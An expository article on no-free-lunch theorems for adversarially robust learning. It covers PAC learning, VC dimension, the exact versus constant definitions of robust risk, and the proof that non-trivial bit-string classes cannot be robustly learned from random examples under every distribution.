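# No-free-lunch theorems for robust learning

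## What does ordinary learning theory promise, and what does its no-free-lunch theorem forbid?

In machine learning, a no-free-lunch theorem is a proof that no single method of learning succeeds on every problem. The no-free-lunch theorems for robust learning concern a harder task than usual, in which a classifier must give the right answer even when an adversary has slightly altered the input. Interest in the task grew after 2013, when two groups independently found that small, deliberate changes to an input could make an accurate classifier fail. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) reproduces a well-known example in which a classifier mistook a picture of a school bus for an ostrich after such a change.

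Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues proved the central negative result in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019). They showed that, except in trivial cases, random examples alone are not enough for robust learning without assumptions about the data, even if the adversary can change only one bit of the input. Other theorems use a different definition of error and guarantee robust learning for a very wide range of problems. All of these results build on ordinary learning theory, which has no adversary.

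### Probably approximately correct learning

Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s and Valiant in 1984 laid the foundations of ordinary learning theory. Its standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the framework with medical images. Each input x is a scan, and its label is 1 if the scan shows a certain abnormality and 0 if it does not. An unknown distribution D determines how likely each scan is to appear, and an unknown target function c gives each scan its correct label.

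The learner is an algorithm. It receives m random examples, which are labelled inputs drawn independently from D, and it cannot choose them. It then outputs a function h, the hypothesis. The error of h is the probability that h and c disagree on a fresh input from D:

err(h) = P[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

No learner can guarantee zero error, because a sample may be unrepresentative, and even a good sample will miss some rare inputs. The framework therefore tolerates a probability δ of drawing a bad sample and an error of up to ε after a good one. A learner PAC-learns a class C of functions if, for every ε and δ, there is a number m such that, for every target function in C and every distribution D, the learner given m random examples outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest such m is the sample complexity.

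This guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that the same m works for every distribution, but it assumes that the training and test inputs come from the same distribution. If the inputs are strings of n bits, learning is statistically efficient, regardless of running time, when m grows no faster than a polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

So far we have assumed that the target belongs to C, which is called the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, the labels need not come from any function in C, and even two identical scans may have different labels. A small error may then be impossible for any learner, so the goal is an error at most ε above that of the best function in C.

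The most obvious way to learn is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the function in C that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. In the realizable setting the target itself makes none, so ERM always finds a function that is consistent with all the examples. For a finite class, a short calculation shows why this is enough:

1. Take any function in C whose error exceeds ε. It agrees with the target on one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and on all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
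2. If C has |C| functions, the probability that even one such bad function is consistent with the whole sample is at most |C|·e^(−εm).
3. This is no more than δ as soon as m ≥ (ln |C| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The bound does not depend on the distribution D, so the guarantee holds for all distributions at once. The bound depends on |C| only through its logarithm, so the class can be very large. For a class of 2^100 functions, with ε and δ both at 0.01, about 7,400 examples are enough.

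ERM is a proper learner, meaning that its output always belongs to C. An improper learner may output any function. In ordinary learning, this freedom hardly changes the number of examples needed, but it can greatly reduce the running time. Gourdeau gives the example of formulas that join three conjunctions with "or". Unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can properly learn this class. An improper learner can instead output a formula from a larger class, those that join clauses of at most three literals (bits or their negations) with "and". This class contains every function in the smaller one and can be learned in polynomial time.

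### The classical no-free-lunch theorem

The bound for finite classes is useless if C contains every function on the input space X. C then has 2^|X| functions, so for small ε the bound requires more examples than there are inputs, and no learner can do better.

Wolpert (1996) proved the original result of this kind in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, measuring error only on inputs outside the training set. Loosely put, for any two learning algorithms, as many targets favour the first as favour the second. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the idea with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. Suppose a learner is trained on six of them, each labelled tasty or not. The remaining two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner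 predicts, it is right about both bowls under one labelling, wrong about both under another, and right about only one under the other two. Its average error over the four labellings is 1/2, the same as guessing by coin flip.

The significance of this result depends on its average, which gives every labelling equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that equal weights describe a universe in which learning is impossible from the start, because the known labels carry no information about the unknown ones. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, responds that the uniform distribution is a tool for comparing algorithms, and denies that the theorems are an argument for equal weights. On his account, anyone who prefers one algorithm to another still needs an assumption about which problems occur.

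The textbook version of the theorem avoids this dispute because its conclusion involves no average over targets. It also counts errors on all inputs, including those in the training set. For any learner and any number m of training examples smaller than half the number of inputs, there are a distribution D and a target f such that, with probability at least 1/7, the learner's hypothesis has error above 1/8. Hirata (2026) checked this theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

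The proof takes 2m inputs, lets D give each the same probability, and labels each by a fair coin toss. The learner receives m random examples, so at least m of the inputs do not appear in its sample. For any unseen input v, the possible labellings fall into pairs that differ only at v. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, and hence the same hypothesis, which is wrong about v under exactly one of them. The learner therefore errs on each unseen input with probability 1/2. The unseen inputs carry at least half of the total probability, so the error, averaged over samples and labellings, is at least 1/4.

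Two small steps finish the argument. If the average over all labellings is at least 1/4, then at least one particular labelling gives an expected error of at least 1/4, and this labelling is the target f. And if p is the probability that the error exceeds 1/8, the expected error can be at most p + (1 − p)/8, which forces p to be at least 1/7. (With more room the learner does even worse. If the input space is at least k times as large as the sample, the same argument gives an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k).)

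For any learner, there is a target f on which it fails. The choice of f depends on the learner, and some other learner succeeds on the same target, such as one that always outputs f without looking at any data. So the theorem rules out a universal learner, one that succeeds wherever some learner succeeds. It leaves open whether a learner can succeed on every target in a restricted class.

### Why finite VC dimension escapes the theorem

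Restricting the class helps, but the number of functions in it is not the right measure of how much restriction is necessary. The threshold functions on the real line, which give 1 to every number at or above some cut-off and 0 to the rest, are very easy to learn even though there are infinitely many of them. The guessing game required every labelling of the 2m inputs to be a possible target, which a large class does not guarantee.

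A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions produce every possible labelling of that set. The VC dimension d of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have d = 1. They shatter any single number but no pair, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger. Classifiers that divide the plane along a straight line have d = 3, because they shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points.

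If a class shatters some set of 2m inputs, the guessing game works with targets from the class, and m examples are too few. A class of infinite VC dimension is therefore not PAC-learnable with any number of examples. If d is finite, the game no longer works once 2m exceeds d. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d labellings of m inputs when m is larger than d. This bound is polynomial in m, while the total number of possible labellings is 2^m. For straight lines and 100 points in the plane, a slightly sharper form of the lemma allows at most 166,751 labellings out of roughly 10^30. Because the class produces so few labellings, the labels in the sample rule out most labellings of the other inputs. With some extra work, the calculation for finite classes then applies with the number of labellings in place of |C|.

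A class is thus PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and the number of examples needed also depends on d. In the realizable setting, every learner needs at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and any consistent learner succeeds with (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, up to constant factors. Some consistent learners do need the extra log(1/ε) factor. In 2016 Hanneke found a learner that avoids it, but that learner is fairly complicated. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that a very simple learner achieves the same rate. It splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains a consistent classifier on each, and predicts by majority vote. The resulting function need not belong to C, so this learner is improper. The constant in their bound is ten million, so the bound shows how the required sample size grows but not how much data to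 collect in practice.

In the agnostic setting, the number of examples needed rises to the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε², and Ben-David and colleagues recall that ERM attains this rate. Cutting ε by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many examples in the realizable setting and about a hundred times as many in the agnostic one.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that guarantees of this kind are relative to a model. ERM takes two inputs, the data and a class, and its justification is that it does well relative to whatever class it is given. That seems right, and it shows that ordinary learning theory has to restrict the class but can allow any distribution.

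### Bit strings and five classes of functions

Much of the theory of robust learning concerns inputs from {0,1}^n, the set of strings of n bits. The usual test cases are five simple classes of functions on these strings, all of which are efficiently PAC-learnable.

| Class | How the label depends on the input | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Dictators | One fixed bit, or its negation, is the label | at most 1 + log₂ n |
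| Parities | 1 if a fixed set of positions holds an odd number of ones | n |
| Monotone conjunctions | 1 exactly when every bit in a fixed set is 1 | n |
| Decision lists | The first test in a fixed list that the input passes decides the label | at most of order n log n, if each test concerns one bit |
| Halfspaces | 1 if a weighted sum of the bits reaches a cut-off | n + 1 |

For example, a learner for monotone conjunctions starts with the conjunction of all n bits. Whenever an example with label 1 has a 0 in some position, the learner strikes out that position, because the target cannot depend on it. Suppose n = 5 and the target requires bits 1 and 3. The positive example 11101 eliminates position 4, and the positive example 10110 then eliminates positions 2 and 5, which leaves the target. The learner never strikes out a position that the target needs, so its hypothesis can err only by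 giving 0 to an input whose true label is 1.

The other classes also have simple learners. For parities, the examples form a system of linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination solves. For halfspaces, the learner uses linear programming. For decision lists, the learner finds a test for which all the examples that pass share one label, adds it to the end of the list, sets those examples aside and repeats. Allowing tests that combine up to k bits raises the bound on the VC dimension to the order of n^k·log n, which is still polynomial in n for any fixed k.

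Some of these classes contain others. Every monotone conjunction is also a decision list that checks the required bits one at a time, answers 0 at the first bit that is 0, and answers 1 if there is none. It is also a halfspace, since all k required bits are 1 exactly when they add up to at least k. A proof that monotone conjunctions are hard to learn in some sense therefore carries over to decision lists and halfspaces.

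### The adversary at test time

PAC error weights each input by its probability under D, so a hypothesis can have zero error and still be wrong on any set of inputs that has probability zero. This does no harm as long as the test inputs come from D, but an adversary who can alter a test input can move it into such a set.

On bit strings, the natural measure of an alteration is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2. An adversary with budget ρ may replace a test input x with any string z in the Hamming ball of radius ρ around x, meaning any string at distance at most ρ from x. Even a small budget allows many choices. For strings of length n = 100 and a budget of ρ = 3, the ball contains 166,751 strings. The budget may also grow with n, and much of the theory concerns how fast it can grow before learning becomes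 infeasible. For inputs made of real numbers, another measure of distance replaces the Hamming distance.

This kind of attack, called an evasion attack, happens after training, and the learner's random examples are clean. Poisoning attacks, in which the adversary corrupts the training data, are a separate problem.

A robust learner must output a hypothesis that, for all but a small fraction of test inputs x, is correct on every altered input z in the ball around x. This requirement leaves open whether the correct label for z is the label of x or the label that the target gives z.

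## What counts as an error once the input has been altered?

Suppose an adversary turns a test input x into a nearby string z, and the target labels x as 1 but z as 0. If the hypothesis answers 1 on z, its answer matches the label of the original input but not the label of the input it received. Some researchers count this answer as correct and others as an error. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that confusing the definitions has led to claims that only seem to contradict each other.

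### Two definitions of robust risk

Write B_ρ(x) for the Hamming ball of radius ρ around x. The exact-in-the-ball risk of a hypothesis h, or exact risk for short, is the probability that this ball contains a string on which h disagrees with the target c:

R^E_ρ(h, c) = P[h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in B_ρ(x)], with x drawn from D.

The constant-in-the-ball risk, or constant risk, is the probability that the ball contains a string on which h disagrees with the label of x:

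R^C_ρ(h, c) = P[h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in B_ρ(x)], with x drawn from D.

The second formula differs from the first only in replacing c(z) with c(x). h has exact risk 0 only if it reproduces every label change the target makes inside the ball, and constant risk 0 only if it gives the whole ball the label of its centre. When ρ = 0, the ball contains only x, so both risks equal the ordinary error. For larger ρ, the ball still contains x, so neither risk can be smaller than the ordinary error.

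Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the exact risk "error-region" risk, because the adversary succeeds by pushing the input into the region where h and c disagree. They call the constant risk "corrupted-instance" risk, because z is a corrupted copy of x and the classifier has to recover x's label. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, call the two risks "true label loss" and "stability loss".

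Many works use a third definition, prediction-change risk, which compares h(z) with h(x) and does not use the target. A function that gives every input the same label has prediction-change risk 0 however often it is wrong, so a learner needs another goal as well.

### An example in which the two risks disagree

Let the first three bits of every input be 000 or 111, each with probability 1/2. Let the target be bit 1, and let ρ = 1. Two hypotheses, the target itself and the majority of the first three bits, agree on every input that can occur, so both have ordinary error 0.

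Take an input that starts with 111, whose label is 1. If the adversary flips bit 1, the string starts with 011. The target's label for this new string is 0, while the majority is still 1. If the adversary flips any other bit, both functions still answer 1. Inputs that start with 000 behave in the same way with the labels reversed. The risks are therefore:

| Hypothesis | Exact risk | Constant risk |
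|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 (the target) | 0 | 1 |
| Majority of bits 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |

The target has exact risk 0 because it cannot differ from itself. Its constant risk is 1 because the adversary can always change the target's output by flipping bit 1. The same flip doesn't change the majority, so the majority has constant risk 0 but exact risk 1.

Either risk can be 0 while the other is 1, so without further assumptions, a proof that a learner has a low value of one implies nothing about the other.

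### How the target can fail against itself

The target always has exact risk 0, but its constant risk can be as high as 1. For example, let c be a parity on at least one bit. Flipping any bit that c counts flips the label, so every input has a neighbour at distance 1 with the opposite label. Therefore R^C_ρ(c, c) = 1 for every distribution and every ρ ≥ 1.

Under the uniform distribution, the function that always answers 0 has a constant risk of only 1/2 against the same parity, because half of the inputs x have label 0, and for those the function is right throughout the ball. A learner that minimised constant risk would therefore choose a function that ignores its input over the true parity.

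Parities are unusually sensitive to single bits, but Gourdeau proves that the same thing happens with every non-constant monotone conjunction under the uniform distribution. Suppose the conjunction requires k bits and ρ = 1. One flip can change the label of x in two cases:

- All k bits are 1, which has probability 1/2^k. Flipping any of them changes the label to 0.
- Exactly one of the k bits is 0, which has probability k/2^k. Flipping that bit changes the label to 1.

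The target's constant risk against itself is thus (k + 1)/2^k, while the function that always outputs 0 has constant risk 1/2^k. For k = 3, the values are 1/2 and 1/8. For k = 10, they are about 1.1% and 0.1%, and the target's risk is still eleven times as high.

The two risks also diverge as the budget grows. When ρ = n, the adversary can produce any string, so a hypothesis has exact risk 0 if it equals the target everywhere and exact risk 1 otherwise. The constant function that always gives the more common label then has the lowest constant risk.

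### When the two risks coincide

Suppose the target never changes label within distance ρ of any input that can occur. Let x be such an input and z any string within distance ρ of x. Then c(z) = c(x), so h(z) differs from c(z) exactly when it differs from c(x). The adversary can therefore cause an error at x under one definition exactly when it can under the other. This holds for every x that can occur, so R^E_ρ(h, c) = R^C_ρ(h, c) for every hypothesis h.

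Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity", and *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of it as a margin condition. In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) expect images and voice recordings to satisfy it when the alterations are small enough. Whether they do is a question about the data that theory cannot settle.

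If the condition fails at some inputs, the argument still works at all the others. The two risks can then differ by at most the probability that the target changes label somewhere in the ball around x. That probability is the target's constant risk against itself, so

|R^E_ρ(h, c) − R^C_ρ(h, c)| ≤ R^C_ρ(c, c).

For a conjunction of ten bits under the uniform distribution with ρ = 1, the choice of definition can thus change the risk of a hypothesis by at most 1.1 percentage points. In the three-bit example, the bound is 100 percentage points, and the actual difference equals it.

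The condition implies that any two possible inputs with different labels are more than 2ρ apart, because otherwise their balls would share a string whose label would have to match both. But a gap of this size does not imply the condition. In the three-bit example, inputs with different labels are at least 3 apart, which is more than 2ρ = 2, yet the target changes label one flip away from every input. The gap guarantees that some function has constant risk 0, but not that the target does.

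Gourdeau points out that "realizable" therefore has two meanings in the literature. In work on exact risk, it means that the target belongs to the class. In work on constant risk, it means that some function in the class has constant risk 0. The three-bit example is realizable by the class of dictators only in the first sense. The class contains the target, but every dictator has constant risk 1 because the adversary can flip the one bit it depends on.

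### What the learner needs to know

Suppose a learner has a training example x with label y and wants to check whether a hypothesis h makes a robust error there. Under the constant definition, it only has to check whether h gives the label y to every string in the ball around x. Under the exact definition, it has to compare h with the target on every string in the ball, but the example gives the target's label only for x.

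A learner with only random examples therefore has enough information to calculate the constant risk on its training sample, but usually not the exact risk. It can minimise the constant risk on the sample by robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which means choosing the function in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training examples. Minimising the exact risk on the sample requires extra information, such as answers to questions about the target near the examples. A learner can still achieve a low exact risk without being able to measure it, and several of Gourdeau's positive results are of this kind.

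Even with the necessary information, the error can be hard to calculate. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) note in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* that determining whether a hypothesis changes label anywhere in the ball may be intractable. When the inputs are real numbers, the ball contains infinitely many points, so checking them one at a time is impossible under either definition.

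The constant definition also works in the agnostic setting, where there may be no target. The example and its label are then drawn together from a joint distribution, and the constant risk becomes

P[h(z) ≠ y for some z in B_ρ(x)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The exact risk does not carry over in this way, because its formula requires a correct label for every altered string, including strings that never occur naturally. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) uses the agnostic form of the constant risk. Every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable under this kind of risk.

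Liu prefers the constant definition because the true class of an altered input is usually unavailable. Diochnos and colleagues accept that this definition may be a useful approximation in such cases, but they argue that defining a risk should be kept separate from estimating it. Their argument seems right, though it helps only if the approximation is good, and the three-bit example shows how bad the approximation can be.

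### Choosing between the definitions

In the three-bit example, the better hypothesis depends on what the bits mean. Suppose they are three copies of a one-bit message, sent over a line that may corrupt one of them. The receiver wants the original message, so the majority is the right rule and constant risk is the right measure. Now suppose instead that bit 1 records whether a patient carries a certain gene, which is also the label, and that the other two bits record traits that have so far always accompanied the gene. A string that starts with 011 then describes a patient who has both traits but not the gene. The majority rule misclassifies this patient, and only exact risk counts the mistake.

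The main argument for exact risk is that it measures errors against the target's labels, even near a decision boundary, where the target changes label. If two inputs with different labels both occur and are close enough for their balls to share a string, every hypothesis, even the target, makes an error on that string for one of the two inputs under the constant definition. The target makes no error under the exact definition. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore recommend exact risk when a considerable share of the probability lies near the boundary.

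Diochnos and colleagues showed experimentally how far constant risk can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a poor hypothesis look robust. They used a learner for monotone conjunctions that starts with the full conjunction and removes bits. With n = 100 and uniformly distributed inputs, they gave it 7,232 examples, enough to guarantee an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. They then measured how many bits an adversary must flip, on average, to cause an error, and repeated this 500 times for each of 30 target sizes.

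When the target required 20 bits or more, the training sample almost never contained a positive example, so the learner struck nothing out and its hypothesis output 0 on every string except the one made entirely of ones. Under the constant definition, the adversary had to make this hypothesis output 1 by turning every 0 in the input into a 1, which took about 50 flips. Under the exact definition, the adversary only had to turn on the bits that the target required, which took about 10 flips for a target of 20 bits. The true label was then 1, but the hypothesis still output 0. The constant definition thus made the hypothesis look about five times as robust because its output hardly ever changed.

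The gap depends on the learner as well as the definitions. The two measures were much closer for a second algorithm, which considered only conjunctions of at most eight bits.

Another objection to constant risk is that it can conflict with accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a simple setting a classifier cannot have both high robustness in the constant sense and high ordinary accuracy. Suggala and colleagues attribute this conflict to the definition, which penalises a classifier for changing its answer even where the true label changes. They propose counting only alterations that leave the true label unchanged, and only at inputs the classifier originally got right. They prove that under this definition a classifier can be optimal for both accuracy and robustness. Their proof allows any measurable function as a classifier,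 so it does not show that a learner can achieve both from a finite sample.

The compromise is a weaker requirement than either of the main definitions. In the three-bit example, both the target and the majority have risk 0 under it, because flipping bit 1 changes the true label and so no longer counts. The learner also still needs the truth at unseen inputs, since someone must decide which alterations preserve the label. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) instead proposes letting the size of the ball depend on how well separated the classes are in each region.

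The case for constant risk is strongest when the classes are well separated and the target is stable around every input that occurs. The target then has constant risk 0, the conflict with accuracy disappears, and the learner can measure its progress on the training data. But a distribution-free theory of learning the target cannot assume these conditions, because they restrict the distribution and the target. Gourdeau and colleagues chose exact risk for their theorems partly because it was less well understood, and partly because they wanted the adversary to succeed only by finding inputs on which the hypothesis and the target differ.

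## Why can almost no class be robustly learned from random examples alone?

Under exact risk, the target itself is always a perfect hypothesis, but the learner still has to find it, or something close to it, from random examples. Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that no learner can do this for every distribution unless the class is so small that a single example identifies the target. The class of dictators is already too large, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

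### The theorem

Robust learning is defined as PAC learning with exact risk in place of ordinary error. For a given budget ρ, learning is efficient if poly(n, 1/ε, 1/δ) random examples are enough for every target in the class and every distribution. The learner may be improper, and its running time does not matter.

A class is trivial if it has at most two functions and, if there are two, they differ on every input. The two constant functions form a trivial class, and so do a parity and its negation. Gourdeau points out that the only function that can join another in a trivial class is its negation. Equivalently, a class is trivial exactly when any two of its functions that agree on one input agree on every input, which means that one label determines all the others.

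The theorem is that, for ρ = 1, a class is efficiently robustly learnable for every distribution if and only if it is trivial.

For the "if" part, a learner needs at most one example to identify the target in a trivial class, and the target has exact risk 0 for every budget. For the "only if" part, it is enough to prove the case ρ = 1, because a larger budget enlarges the ball around each input and so cannot lower the exact risk of any hypothesis.

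The five test classes (dictators, parities, monotone conjunctions, decision lists and halfspaces) are all non-trivial when inputs have at least two bits. The class containing only the dictators on bits 1 and 2 is also non-trivial.

### Two dictators that no sample can tell apart

In the 2021 journal version, Gourdeau and colleagues begin with two dictators, c₁, which returns the first bit of the input, and c₂, which returns the second. Under a distribution in which the first two bits are always equal and every other bit is a fair coin toss, the two functions give the same label to every input that can occur. The learner therefore cannot tell from any number of examples whether the target is c₁ or c₂.

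If a test input starts with 11, the adversary can flip bit 1 so that the string starts with 01. The correct label for the new string is 0 if the target is c₁ and 1 if the target is c₂, so whichever label the hypothesis gives it is wrong for one of the two targets. The adversary can do the same to every other input, so the exact risk of c₁ measured against c₂ is 1.

An inequality turns this into a bound for every hypothesis. Write R(h, c) for the exact risk of h against c. For any functions c₁, c₂ and h, any distribution and any budget,

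R(c₁, c₂) ≤ R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂).

If an input x counts towards the left side of the inequality, the ball around x contains a string z on which c₁ and c₂ differ. Then h(z) must differ from c₁(z) or c₂(z), so x also counts towards at least one of the terms on the right, which proves the inequality. Gourdeau calls it a triangle inequality because the exact risk acts as a distance between functions.

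For the two dictators, the left side is 1, so every hypothesis has robust risk at least 1/2 against c₁ or c₂. If a coin toss decides which is the target, the expected risk is at least 1/2 for every learner and every sample size. At least one of the two targets therefore gives an expected risk of at least 1/2. An ordinary PAC learner can succeed by returning either c₁ or c₂, since both have ordinary error 0 whichever is the target.

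The learner cannot get below the bound of 1/2 by combining the two candidates. Suppose it outputs "1 if bits 1 and 2 are both 1". The adversary can turn 11 or 00 into either 01 or 10, and this hypothesis answers 0 on both. It is wrong on 10 if the target is c₁ and on 01 if the target is c₂, so its risk is 1 against both. A better combination follows bit 1 when bit 3 is 0 and bit 2 when bit 3 is 1. Its risk is exactly 1/2 against each target, so the bound is tight for this pair.

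The bound rises with more copies of the same bit. Suppose the first k bits are always equal and the target is one of the k dictators on them. For any input, the hypothesis can be right on the whole ball for at most one of these targets, because any two of them disagree once one of their two bits is flipped. The average risk over the k targets is therefore at least 1 − 1/k. This bound is 2/3 in the earlier example of a gene and two traits that always accompany it, and 0.99 if all 100 bits of a string are always equal.

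### From dictators to every non-trivial class

For an arbitrary non-trivial class, the proof needs a similar pair of functions and an input at which the adversary can exploit their difference. It finds them as follows:

1. Choose two different functions c₁ and c₂ in the class that agree on some input x. Such a pair exists because otherwise any two functions in the class would differ everywhere, and the class would be trivial.
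2. Choose an input x′ on which c₁ and c₂ disagree. There must be one, since they are different functions.
3. Walk from x to x′ by flipping, one at a time, the bits in which they differ. The walk starts at an agreement and ends at a disagreement, so at some step it passes from one to the other.
4. Let z be the string just before that step. The functions agree on z and disagree on a string one flip away.

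For example, suppose one monotone conjunction on five bits requires bits 1 and 2 to be 1, and another requires bits 1 and 3 to be 1. Both label 00000 as 0, but they disagree on 11000. The walk from 00000 to 11000 passes through 10000, where they still agree, so z is 10000.

The simplest way to finish the proof is to put all the probability on z. Every training example is then 10000 with label 0, so examples after the first add no information. Every test input is also 10000 until the adversary flips bit 2 to produce 11000, whose correct label is 1 for one candidate and 0 for the other. Whichever label the hypothesis assigns to 11000, its exact risk is 1 for at least one of the candidates.

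Gourdeau remarks that the argument for dictators extends to non-trivial classes, so they are not robustly learnable even with an infinite sample. After a single example, the learner can have an ordinary error of 0 and still have a robust risk of 1, the maximum, for one of the two targets.

The two kinds of error differ because ordinary error weights a mistake on a string y by the probability of y, while exact risk counts the probability of the ball around y, which contains every input from which the adversary can reach y. In the example, 11000 has probability 0, but the ball around it has probability 1. Gourdeau and colleagues use this fact to show that, for any fixed distribution, a hypothesis with sufficiently small exact risk must equal the target on every string the adversary can reach from an input with nonzero probability. The learner must therefore know the target's value even on strings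 that may never appear as examples.

In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues gave a version for monotone conjunctions and any budget ρ below n. They put all the probability on the string of zeros. One candidate conjunction requires the first ρ bits to be 1, and the other requires the first ρ + 1. The two agree on every string fewer than ρ flips from zero but disagree on the string whose only ones are the first ρ bits. Even a learner given every label at distance less than ρ from zero could not choose between them.

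### A distribution in which every input can occur

Gourdeau and colleagues' proof uses a distribution under which every input has some chance of appearing, so the difficulty does not come entirely from strings of probability zero.

Let I be the set of positions that matter to c₁ or c₂. Draw the bits independently. Each bit in I matches the corresponding bit of z with probability 1 − η, where η is small, and every other bit is a fair coin toss.

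If an example matches z in all the positions in I, then c₁ and c₂ give it the same label. All m examples match in this way with probability (1 − η)^(m|I|), and the sample then contains no information about which function is the target. A test input matches z in the same positions with probability (1 − η)^|I|, and whenever it does, one flip is enough to make the functions disagree. Together with the triangle inequality, this gives a lower bound on the expected robust risk when a coin toss chooses the target:

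expected risk ≥ ½ · (1 − η)^(m|I|) · (1 − η)^|I|.

The dictators on bits 1 and 2 have two relevant positions. Let z be the string of zeros, η = 0.001 and m = 300. The probability that both bits are 0 in every example is 0.999^600, or about 0.55. The adversary can make these two dictators disagree on any input, so R(c₁, c₂) is exactly 1 and the last factor in the bound is unnecessary. The expected robust risk is at least half of 0.55, or about 0.27.

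The same calculation bounds the probability of failure. Whenever the sample fails to separate the dictators, the hypothesis has a risk of at least 1/2 against one of them. So for at least one of the two targets, the learner has a probability of at least 0.27 of outputting a hypothesis with a risk of 1/2 or more, and it cannot guarantee a risk below 1/2 with 75% confidence. Yet the two dictators disagree on only about one input in 500, so choosing the wrong one gives an ordinary error of about 0.2%.

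### The order in which m and the distribution are chosen

With η fixed at 0.001, a learner that can collect more data soon overcomes the problem. A single example in which bits 1 and 2 differ reveals which dictator is the target, and 3,000 examples almost always include one. To defeat the larger sample, the proof has to choose a smaller η:

| Examples m | η | Chance that the sample does not separate the dictators | Lower bound on expected robust risk |
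|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.001 | about 0.55 | about 0.27 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | about 0.002 | about 0.001 |
| 3,000 | 0.0001 | about 0.55 | about 0.27 |
| 300,000 | 0.000001 | about 0.55 | about 0.27 |

Distribution-free learning requires one value of m that works for every distribution, so finding a bad distribution for each m is enough to refute it. The table shows how to find one. For any pair of functions in any non-trivial class, setting η = 1/((m + 1)|I|) keeps the expected risk at 1/8 or more, however large m is.

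A learner can still succeed if every string has positive probability and the number of examples may depend on the distribution. Let p be the probability of the rarest string. With (n·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/p examples, the sample contains all 2^n strings with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner can memorise the target. This number is finite for each such distribution but grows without limit as p approaches 0.

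When all the probability is on z, the order is reversed. The distribution comes first, and every m fails for it. This version of the proof therefore rules out any bound on the sample size, whereas the version in which every input can occur rules out only a uniform bound.

Gourdeau and colleagues choose an η between these cases, one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in n, for instance n^(−log₂ n). With a single sequence of distributions, one for each n, any polynomial sample size is then too small once n is large enough. At n = 100, this η is about 5 · 10⁻¹⁴. If a learner draws n³ examples, which is one million, the probability that all of them match z in the relevant positions is above 99.999%.

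### Comparison with the classical theorem

The classical no-free-lunch theorem has a similar proof, which also picks a target at random from several that produce the same training data. In both theorems, the target that defeats a learner depends on the learner.

In the classical no-free-lunch proof, the learner makes mistakes on inputs that are missing from the sample but carry at least half of the probability. More examples would reveal those inputs, so as the sample size m grows, the proof needs larger sets of inputs and a class that can label each set in every possible way. The proof doesn't apply to a class of finite VC dimension, because such a class can't label any set larger than its VC dimension in every possible way.

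In the robust proof, the learner makes its mistake on a string that may have probability zero. More examples need not reveal that string, so the argument works for any number of examples. It needs only two functions and one string on which they differ. No number of examples is enough to robustly learn the class of two dictators, whereas the finite-class bound guarantees that 530 examples are enough for ordinary learning of any class of two functions, with ε and δ both at 0.01.

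Restricting the class therefore almost never makes robust learning possible. VC dimension does not determine whether a class is robustly learnable. The class of the two constant functions and the class of the dictators on bits 1 and 2 both have VC dimension 1, but only the first is robustly learnable, and it requires just one example.

Unlike this result, the classical theorem constructs a new distribution for each sample size m. On a countable set of inputs, a learner that memorises its examples eventually achieves a small ordinary error for any fixed distribution and target, because the total probability of the unseen inputs tends to zero. No learner can do the same for exact risk, because the distribution concentrated on z is a counterexample for every sample size.

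### Is the bad distribution too contrived?

Gourdeau concedes that the distribution behind the theorem is "quite unnatural" and asks whether it is fair to test a learner on it. If one feature duplicates another, an input in which the two differ may not represent anything meaningful, and perhaps no algorithm should have to classify it.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the features are. Suppose one bit records whether a patient's temperature is above 38 °C and another whether it is above 100.4 °F. These are the same temperature, so the two bits must agree for every patient. A record in which they differ contains a mistake and has no true label of its own, so exact risk is the wrong measure. But in the example of the gene and its accompanying traits, a patient can have the traits without the gene. That patient has a correct diagnosis, even if no such patient appeared in the training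 data.

Bits 1 and 2 also don't have to be perfect duplicates. With η = 0.001, inputs in which they differ do occur and have true labels, but a sample of 300 probably won't contain one. Ordinary PAC learning still succeeds on all of these distributions.

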